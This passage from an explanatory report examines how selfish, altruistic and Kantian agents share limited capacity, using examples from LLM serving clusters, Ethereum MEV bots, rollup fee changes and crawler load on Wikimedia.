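Mixing selfish agents with agents that weigh the group's interest causes other problems. Suppose one of the five agents in the first example is selfish and the other four have weights above 0.85. The selfish agent demands 10 units. The others cut back until the total is 20, which avoids an overload but leaves them only 2.5 units each if they share equally, a quarter of what the selfish agent gets. Two selfish agents would leave nothing for the other three, and three would overload the resource whatever the others did. Mumcu and Yilmaz leave agents with different weights to future work, and Huang and colleagues warn that even one selfish agent can cause a collapse.

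Altruists can also make total delay longer than it would be if everyone were selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) gives an example that also applies to servers. Server P always takes 2 seconds, server Q takes x/500 seconds when it has x jobs, and server R always takes 1 second. Of a thousand jobs, 500 can use only P or Q, and the other 500 can use any server.

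If all the jobs are selfish, the restricted jobs can use Q and the others R. Every job then takes 1 second, and the total of 1,000 seconds is the lowest possible. If the restricted jobs are altruistic and the selfish jobs fill Q first, an altruist that joined Q would take about 1 second and add about 1 second to the delay of the others. That is no better for the group than 2 seconds on P, so the altruists use P. The selfish jobs have no reason to leave Q, since R is no faster. The total rises to 1,500 seconds because the altruists have given up their places on Q to jobs that would have done just as well on R.

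Brown proved that this is the worst case for straight-line delays in series-parallel networks, which consist of links joined one after another or side by side. The harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic, when total delay can reach 1.5 times the all-selfish total. That ratio exceeds 4/3, the highest possible ratio of all-selfish delay to the optimum. With delays of degree p, the maximum is 1 + p/2. However, adding altruists never raises total delay if every job can use any of a set of parallel servers, so the danger in a simple cluster comes from restrictions on which jobs can run where.

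### What if everyone did the same?

An altruist still takes the other agents' choices as given. The economist John Roemer proposed that each agent instead consider what would happen if everyone changed their action in the same way. In a Kantian equilibrium, which he named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, no agent would prefer such a change. When the agents are alike, each picks the action it would most like all of them to take. When they differ, each can consider all of them raising or lowering their demands by the same percentage or the same amount.

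In the example of five agents and a capacity of 20, a Kantian agent compares the payoffs when everyone demands 3 units, 4 units, 5 units and so on. The best common demand is 4, or C/n in general, for any β above 1. This doesn't require a weight that rises with the number of agents, and everyone receives the same share.

Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, turned this idea into a learning algorithm. Each agent estimates the long-term value of every action assuming everyone takes it, and updates an estimate only after a round in which all the agents took the same action. An agent needs to observe its own reward, the shared situation and whether all the actions matched.

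Kant-Q was tested on a fishery with up to 200 agents. The lake holds 20 tons of fish per agent, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Agents trained with Kant-Q took 10 tons a month each, which the lake could sustain, and caught 120 tons each in a year. Selfish learners emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each.

This success depended on the agents coordinating during training. They shared a source of random numbers, so they all tried the same catch at the same time. When 200 agents explored separately, their actions almost never matched, they learned very little, and they did no better than the selfish learners. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained five agents on the group's average reward. In their best setting, these agents averaged 113 tons each, but the shares were unequal because the group's average doesn't depend on how the catch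 is divided.

The Kantian test works less well for choosing servers. In the example of a thousand jobs, each job takes 1 second whether they all use server A or all use server B, so picking one action for everybody gains nothing. Agents would need a common rule that lets them act differently, such as tossing a coin. That would cut the average delay to about 0.75 seconds, close to the planner's result, but Kant-Q cannot represent such rules.

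A selfish agent also has no incentive to reason this way. If four of the five agents demand 4 units and the fifth demands 10, the fifth gets a payoff of about 8.1 and the others get about 2.1 each. Kant-Q does not detect or punish such behaviour. It is naturally suited to copies of one system, where an agent can reasonably expect the others to decide as it does.

Language models can follow Kantian instructions to some extent. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, Samoylenko used a game modelled on agents that share limited local computing resources. The paper compared agents prompted to maximise their own payoffs with agents prompted to consider what would happen if others followed the same rule. The Kantian prompts could produce more cooperative reasoning, but the results depended on how the prompt described the rule, and weaker models sometimes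 appeared to do better than stronger ones. A designer would therefore have to test the specific prompt on the model they plan to use.

### Handing the choice to a mediator

Selfish agents may agree to let a mediator act for them if what it demands for them depends on who else joins. Suppose a mediator offers to make demands for the five agents. If all five join, it demands 4 units for each. If any agent refuses, it demands 10 units for each agent that joined.

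When the other four agents have joined, the fifth gets 4 by joining and at most 0.4 by refusing, because the load would then be at least 40. If another agent has refused, the fifth still loses nothing by joining, because the mediator then demands what a selfish agent would have demanded. Joining is therefore never worse than refusing.

The arrangement depends on the threat. If the mediator kept the total at 20 after a refusal, the refuser would get 10 units and the mediator's members 2.5 each, so every agent would want to be the one that stayed out. But the threat also makes the arrangement fragile, because one faulty or stubborn agent is enough to bring back the overload. In general, a mediator can sustain any outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could secure if the others acted together against it.

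In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that mediators should intervene earlier, when companies decide what kind of AI agent to deploy. Their mediators can ban options, add payments, send private recommendations or control what the companies know. In one example, two companies deploy agents that bargain with each other. Each company chooses a strong or a cheap model, and company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices.

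| Arrangement | Payoff of company 1 | Payoff of company 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Tool banned: cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Banning the tool raises the total but leaves company 2 slightly worse off, so company 2 would not agree to the ban unless company 1 compensated it. Madmon and Tennenholtz do not model mediators that companies can choose to join, but their figures show what one could achieve. If both companies joined, the mediator could deploy strong models without the tool. If only one joined, it could give that company the agent the company would have chosen for itself. A company that refused would get at most 3.90, so both would join. The total would be 8.14, so a voluntary mediator would achieve only part of the ban's benefit.

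Private recommendations can help agents that need to avoid one another, and they require less power because agents remain free to ignore them. On the two roads with 50 agents, a mediator could send 25 to each. An agent would take 60 minutes if it followed its recommendation and 61.6 if it alone switched. As Madmon and Tennenholtz explain, no agent gains by disobeying such a recommendation as long as the others obey theirs. But recommendations cannot make agents bear the delay they cause others, so they cannot produce the even split of the thousand jobs. Any job told to use server A would do better on B.

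### Controlling part of the traffic

In Stackelberg routing, a central router places some of the jobs first, and self-interested agents then place the rest. The router therefore has to plan for how the agents will react.

In the thousand-job example, the router should send its jobs to server A, where no selfish job would go. If it controls 100 jobs, the total delay falls from 1,000 seconds to 910. With 250 jobs it falls to 812.5, and with 500 it reaches the minimum of 750. Controlling a tenth of the jobs achieves more than a third of the possible saving.

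A router can also avoid the mistake that altruists make in Brown's example. If it controlled the 500 restricted jobs, it would put them all on server Q first. The selfish jobs would then use R, and every job would take 1 second.

Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case guarantees for a nonatomic mixture of selfish and altruistic traffic also apply when a router controls the altruistic share. For parallel servers that every job can use, a router that controls a share s of the traffic can keep total delay to at most 1/s times the minimum, so control over half the traffic keeps it to at most twice the minimum. This holds for any delay function d for which x·d(x) is convex, including those of nearly full queues, where the ratio of total delay to the minimum has no finite limit if all traffic is selfish. But Brown cites a proof that no finite guarantee is possible in complex networks if any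 fixed share of the traffic stays selfish.

In *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild*, Wang, Shen and colleagues apply Stackelberg routing to a system of several language models. Their measure of delay combines congestion with prediction errors, and they arrange the paths in parallel to keep the price of anarchy below a constant.

A selfish agent would not normally hand its job to such a router. When the router sends 500 jobs to server A, they take twice as long as the free jobs on B, so any of them would gain by leaving. Drawing lots for the places on B would not stop jobs from leaving either. If the router handled all thousand jobs this way, each would expect to take 0.75 seconds, still longer than if it left and went straight to B.

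The router's operator therefore needs to own the jobs already, have the power to compel others, or have a way to compensate the jobs sent to the slower server. Payments from the jobs on B to those on A would work, but the refunded toll described earlier has the same effect and keeps the jobs evenly divided without a router.

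## What has been observed in working systems?

The operator of a language-model service controls where each request runs, so it can use a central router without needing anyone's agreement. On a public blockchain or an open website, outsiders decide how much to use, and the operator can only set the terms. Evidence from all three kinds of system shows how well game-theoretic models describe real competition for capacity.

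### Serving a language model

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of computation. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each new token it reads stored results, called the cache, for all the earlier ones. The cache takes up a lot of memory, but if a later request begins with the same text, the server can reuse the results for that text and skip part of the prompt processing.

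Dynamo, software from the chip maker NVIDIA, runs the two stages on separate groups of GPUs. Georgiou models a Dynamo cluster as three linked games. In one, the two groups compete for a fixed number of GPUs. Another concerns the cache. When fast memory is full, storing one request's results can push out another's, which the cluster may have to compute again. In the third, the routing game, requests compete for workers, each a set of GPUs running one copy of the model.

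Dynamo's router normally sends each request to the worker with the lowest score. The score is the number of blocks of text the worker would have to process from scratch, multiplied by a weight, plus the number of blocks it is already handling. Suppose a prompt has 10 blocks. Worker 1 has 8 of them in its cache and is handling 12 blocks for other requests, while worker 2 has none in its cache and is handling 5. With a weight of 1, the scores are 14 and 15, so the request goes to worker 1, even though it is busier. With a weight of 0.5, the scores are 13 and 10, so the request goes to worker 2.

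Rosenthal's guarantee of a stable division still holds if the contents of the caches are fixed, even though two requests can face different costs on the same worker. Each request's saving on each worker is then a constant, so subtracting all the requests' savings from Rosenthal's potential gives a number that still changes by exactly what a moving request gains or loses. Georgiou argues that the cache removes the guarantee because these costs differ, but the guarantee is in doubt only because requests also change what the caches hold for others.

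### From 64 requests to 128

The main experiment used three machines with eight GPUs each and a model with 340 billion parameters. One worker processed prompts and two generated tokens. Georgiou raised the number of requests in progress in steps, keeping it fixed during each step. The waits and gaps in the table are 99th percentiles.

| Requests in progress | Inefficiency index | Wait for first token (seconds) | Gap between tokens (milliseconds) | Requests finished per second |
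|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4 | 0.07 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 18.7 | 0.74 | 22.7 | 10.2 |
| 96 | 18.7 | 0.54 | 22.5 | 15.3 |
| 128 | 27.9 | 16.2 | 22.6 | 16.5 |
| 256 | 176.9 | 83.2 | 22.3 | 17.6 |
| 512 | 248.2 | 113 | 22.2 | 18.0 |

The index is the total time that recent requests took, divided by an estimate of the total under the best assignment of the same requests to workers. A true price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum, with both measured in the same way. Here the time was measured whether or not the system was in equilibrium, and the estimate comes from a formula whose constants Georgiou did not fit to the machines. An index of 19 therefore does not mean that the cluster was 19 times slower than it could have been. The index is 84 even when only one request is in progress and nothing competes with it. Georgiou treats such values at very low load as artefacts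 and relies on the changes at higher loads.

The jump between 96 and 128 requests occurred because the single prompt worker could handle only about 18 requests a second. Having more requests in progress increased the number finished until that limit was reached, after which the extra requests mostly waited for the prompt worker. The workers that generated tokens were as fast as before, so choosing differently among them could not have removed the queue.

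Georgiou's comparison of routing rules supports the reading that most of the index reflects queueing and other delays, not selfish choice. Under the formula for the best assignment, sending requests to workers in turn, at random or to the less busy of two workers picked at random all came within about 10 per cent of the optimum once at least eight requests were in progress. Changing the router's settings made no measurable difference at 64 requests.

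### What the adaptive router achieved

Georgiou also built a controller that changes the router's settings when waits have been rising for some time. The router then chooses a worker at random, favoring those with lower scores, instead of always picking the one with the lowest score. A burst of requests is then less likely to all go to the same worker.

On a 70-billion-parameter model with five workers generating tokens, the controller cut the index under heavy load from 66.4 to 21.5, and the cluster finished 13 per cent fewer requests per second. On the larger model, the 99th-percentile wait for the first token fell from 28.3 to 5.9 seconds, but the cluster finished 36 per cent fewer requests. Each figure is an average of three runs.

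It is unclear how much of this came from better routing. In a steady system, the number of requests in progress equals the number finished per second times the average time each one takes. If the test kept 128 requests in progress on the smaller model, as intended, the average request took about 2.9 seconds with the controller and 2.5 without it, even though the index fell by two thirds. If fewer requests were in progress, the lighter load could explain the shorter waits.

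The larger model's figures suggest a lighter load. After the controller changed the settings, nearly all requests waited less than a second for their first token, and generating the longest permitted answer took under 6 seconds. At 11.6 requests a second, that means at most about 80 requests were in progress, not 128.

### Can a request be selfish?

The router in this cluster sends each new request wherever that request's cost is lowest at that moment, which is what a selfish request would choose. Georgiou argues that the price of anarchy can also measure a routing rule, so the analysis does not require the requests to make choices themselves.

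The reply justifies using the mathematics, but in practice an operator that controls everything and dislikes the result can rewrite the rule, without needing tolls or other incentives. Requests also don't fully behave like selfish players, because a request normally stays where the router put it, even if another worker later becomes less busy.

Self-interest matters more when several customers share a cluster. Georgiou suggests that customers might send dummy prompts to keep their text in the cache, or reserve more capacity than they need. The experiments did not test this behavior. They only lightly tested competition for the cache, because they used five short prompt templates from a single source and the cache never ran out of fast memory. They did not test competition for GPUs, because they kept the number of GPUs for each stage fixed.

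### Bidding wars on Ethereum

Trading bots on a blockchain are much closer to the agents in the theory. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, also stores programs that anyone can pay to run. The network processes transactions in batches called blocks, and each block can hold a limited amount of computation, measured in units of gas.

Some of these programs are exchanges. If one sells a token for 2 ether, Ethereum's currency, and another buys it for 3, a bot can buy from the first and sell to the second in a single transaction, gaining 1 ether. Only the first bot to do this succeeds, so bots compete for an early place in the block as well as for room in it.

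In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded this competition for nine months from computers around the world. At the time, the miners who assembled blocks usually put the transactions that offered the most per unit of gas first. A bot could raise its offer until a miner completed the block, and rivals could see the new offer and outbid it.

In November 2018, someone offered to buy tokens at ten times the market rate, apparently after mistyping an order. Two bots competed for the resulting gain of roughly 267 dollars, making 85 bids between them in about 13 seconds. The opening bid was 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas, and the winning bid was 134. The winner paid about 5 dollars. The loser's transaction also went into the block, where it failed after using about 30 per cent as much gas as the winner's, and the loser paid about 1.50 dollars.

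The fees went to the miner, but the bots wasted the computation for the failed trade and the network traffic for dozens of replaced bids. Most opportunities attracted no bidding war, and across some 139,000 trades the median bot kept 65 per cent of the revenue. Daian and colleagues suggest that bots may have learned to hold their bids down without an agreement, much like the firms in Zai and Berry's simulation that learned to keep prices up.

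The fees also posed a risk to the network. Daian and colleagues coined the term miner-extractable value, or MEV, for the profit a miner can make by controlling transactions and their order. If this profit is high enough, it can give miners a reason to rewrite earlier blocks and take the gains for themselves.

### A price that follows demand

Until August 2021, every Ethereum user paid whatever they had bid, so the best bid depended on what others were bidding at the same moment. The EIP-1559 change then introduced a base fee, which the network calculates from earlier blocks. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020) analysed the proposal before its adoption.

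Each block has a target size and may grow to twice that size. If a block has size s, the target is t and its base fee is r, the fee for the next block is

r · [1 + (s − t)/(8t)].

The base fee rises by 12.5 per cent after a full block and falls by 12.5 per cent after an empty one. Five full blocks in a row would raise a base fee of 100 gwei to about 180. Users can add a tip for the miner and set a limit on the total price. With a base fee of 100 gwei, a tip of 4 and a limit of 200, a user pays 104 gwei per unit of gas.

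The network destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the miner. Otherwise, a miner could privately agree to refund part of it to users, who would then be bidding against one another as before. Destroying the fee also makes the remaining ether more valuable, so it works like a refund to everyone who holds ether. This resembles the refunded tolls described earlier, except that the benefit depends on how much ether each person holds.

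Roughgarden concluded that bidding would become easy for most users, who could enter the most the transaction was worth to them and add a small tip. The exception is during a sudden surge in demand, when blocks reach their maximum size before the base fee catches up and users have to compete through tips.

He did not expect lower average fees. In his example, users want 30 million units of gas per block at a price of zero, and 150,000 fewer for each extra gwei. If a block has room for 12.5 million, the price that matches demand to supply is about 117 gwei. At 50 gwei, users would want 22.5 million units, and no payment rule can remove that shortage of 10 million.

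The base fee also differs from a marginal-cost toll because it keeps average use near a target that people have chosen, whether or not that target reflects the cost of running the network. Roughgarden called the adjustment rule somewhat arbitrary and recommended revising it over time. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021), he also proposed fixing the tip in advance. Users would then have no reason to misstate what a transaction was worth to them, even in a surge, but during surges they could gain from private deals with miners.

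### When attempts cost almost nothing

Much of Ethereum's traffic now runs on rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions themselves and post a record to Ethereum. Rollups usually hide pending transactions, so a bot can't see a trading opportunity in time to bid for it. Instead, it sends a stream of transactions that check prices as they run and trade only if they find a profit.

Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* measured this activity in early 2025. Such bots used about 57 per cent of the gas on the rollup OP Mainnet but paid only about 9 per cent of the fees. On Base, another large rollup, they used 56 per cent of the gas and paid 14 per cent of the fees. One bot on Base made about 350 failed attempts for each successful trade. It used about 132 million units of gas per success, although a simple trade of this kind needs only about 200,000.

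Extra capacity did little for other users at first. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base raised its throughput from 15 million to about 26 million units of gas a second, but the amount left after the bots' use stayed at about 12 million. Other users' share began to grow again after February. Flashbots has an interest in the problem, because it develops auctions for transaction order and recommends one as the remedy. However, *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* reached similar figures with a different method. It attributed 51 per cent of gas on Base and 55 per cent on Optimism to arbitrage bots in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 7 per cent on Arbitrum.

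Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, explain the flood with a model in which anyone may send attempts. In a simple version, one opportunity worth r appears at a random point in a block that has room to spare, and bots send S attempts that run in random order. At least one attempt comes after the opportunity with probability S/(S + 1), and the first of these captures it. If each attempt costs c, bots keep adding attempts until their expected gains equal their costs:

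r·S/(S + 1) = S·c, or S = r/c − 1.

If an opportunity is worth 1 dollar and each attempt to capture it costs 1 cent, bots send 99 attempts and spend 99 cents. At 2 cents an attempt, they send 49. New agents enter until there is nothing left to gain, as in Naor's queue when agents cannot see its length. But with the bots, raising the price removes attempts that were mostly useless.

### What happened when Base raised its price

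Base has since tried both reducing capacity and raising prices. In June 2025 it cut its gas target from 70 million to 50 million units. Over the next 30 days, the bots' gas use fell by 34 per cent and everyone else's by 24 per cent. In December it set a minimum gas price, which it then raised in steps.

| New minimum price (gwei) | Change in bots' gas use | Change in other gas use |
|---|---|---|
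| 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
| 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
| 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

The bots' share of gas peaked above 50 per cent in early 2025 and was mostly below 10 per cent from March to June 2026. The minimum price cannot explain all of the fall, because the bots' use rose after two of the five price increases, as the table shows. Wang and colleagues suggest that more volatile markets may have created more opportunities for the bots at those times, but they had no similar network without a minimum price for comparison.

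The assumption that anyone can enter is also questionable. Flashbots traced more than 80 per cent of this traffic on Base to two operators, who may have kept some profit that open competition would have removed. A few large operators would have reason to send fewer attempts, since many of their own attempts compete with one another.

Flashbots argues that bots limit how far blockchains can grow. Wang and colleagues agree that bots take a rising share of each extra unit of capacity if demand from other users stays the same. If that demand and capacity grow together, their model predicts that the bots' share will level off. This prediction assumes that trading opportunities grow in proportion to ordinary use. That was roughly true on Base, but on Arbitrum, opportunities grew faster than other trading.

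In July 2025 Base also began ranking bids more often, replacing one auction every 2 seconds with ten auctions of a fifth of a second each. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, compared 3,032 competing bots with 8,053 equally active addresses that did not compete for priority. Relative to this group, the fee that bots paid for priority fell by 59 per cent of its earlier level. A shorter auction leaves less time for prices to diverge and for rivals to arrive.

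This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after one, but the other group's fees had little room to fall because it paid almost nothing to begin with. Lower bids also do not mean less waste. The share of all transactions on Base that failed rose from 7.8 to 11.4 per cent between June and August, and Anchuri and colleagues could not determine whether the new auctions caused the increase.

Speed can matter more than money on such networks. *When Priority Fails (2025)* found that bots on five rollups rarely paid for priority, and that failed attempts on the fastest rollups clustered at the start of blocks, as they would in a race to arrive first. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that on Base, the higher bidder lost the trade by arriving late in at most 2.7 per cent of contested opportunities, weighted by value. Price therefore decided most of these contests, at least among the bots that bid.

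### Crawlers on open websites

Crawlers are programs that copy text and pictures from open websites for search engines, archives and AI companies. They share servers and network links with human readers but usually pay the sites nothing, whereas a bot on a blockchain pays something for every attempt.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that the bandwidth used to download pictures and other media from the foundation that runs Wikipedia had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. They attribute most of the increase to programs that gather pictures to train AI models.

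Crawlers also cost a lot to serve relative to their number of page views. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's 2025 presentation *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, bots accounted for 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. If the two figures are comparable, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. These figures cover all bots, including those unrelated to AI.

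The difference comes from how Wikimedia stores its pages. It keeps copies of popular pages in caches, which can serve most human readers using few resources. Crawlers visit every page they can find, including many that nobody has read recently, and requests for those pages go on to the main data centre. A simple congestion game doesn't account for this difference because it assumes that every user adds the same load. A person who opens a popular page may even help the next reader by bringing it into the cache, while a crawler's request for an obscure page is unlikely to help anyone.

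The programmer Willison (2025) points out that Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads, which makes much of this load avoidable. Crawlers probably don't use the downloads because a crawler written for the whole web works on Wikipedia without changes. The crawler's owner would have to pay for the extra programming needed to use them, while Wikimedia pays for the extra load. The published figures show higher costs and more work for Wikimedia's engineers, but not how much longer readers waited.

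### Charging visitors in computation

Some websites now make visitors' computers solve a puzzle before showing them a page. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992 as a defence against junk email. A sender's computer would have to do a small calculation for each message. Somebody writing to a few friends would hardly notice, but the computing time would add up for anyone sending millions.

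Anubis, a free program released in 2025, is a well-known gate of this kind. The website sends the browser a piece of text, and the browser tries one number after another until a standard scrambling function, applied to the text and the number together, gives a result that starts with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ tries on average. The website can check the answer with a single calculation.

It is hard to make the puzzle difficult enough to deter crawlers without shutting out people. If the puzzle requires 16 zeros, solving it takes about 65,500 tries. An old phone that makes 50,000 tries a second needs 1.3 seconds, while a server processor that makes 5 million tries a second needs about 13 milliseconds. If the processor costs 5 cents an hour, a crawler can solve a puzzle for each of a million pages for less than 20 cents.

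To make the crawler pay 1 cent per page, the website would have to require 12 minutes of the processor's time, and the same work would take the old phone 20 hours. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton similarly objected to the email scheme in 2004 because a puzzle hard enough to stop mass senders would also stop some legitimate ones.

The burden falls mainly on people with slow devices or weak batteries, and on anyone whose browser does not run scripts. Gates can also block useful crawlers, such as those that preserve old pages, unless the website makes exceptions. Anubis does not require a new puzzle for every page, which reduces the work for regular readers but also for any crawler that keeps its pass.

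A gate may still work well against crawlers that cannot run the puzzle at all. It then blocks them outright instead of deterring them with extra computation, and it will work only until their owners add the missing software. Like a queue, the puzzle also raises no money for the website to spend on more servers, whereas a fee would.

### How far the theory fits

The blockchain evidence fits the theory best. The bots have owners who profit from them, their attempts use capacity that others could have used, and much of that use disappeared after attempts became more expensive. The crawlers that visit Wikimedia's sites show the same gap between private and shared costs, but there is no comparable record of what their operators would do if they had to pay. In the Dynamo cluster, delay rose sharply near capacity, as queueing theory predicts, but no self-interested choice was involved.

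None of these studies measured a price of anarchy in the strict sense. On Base, for example, the value of the trades and services that the bots displaced is unknown, so the bots' share of gas does not measure lost welfare. The bots and crawlers also follow strategies that their owners wrote or tuned. Their response to prices is therefore only indirect evidence about agents that use a language model to make decisions.
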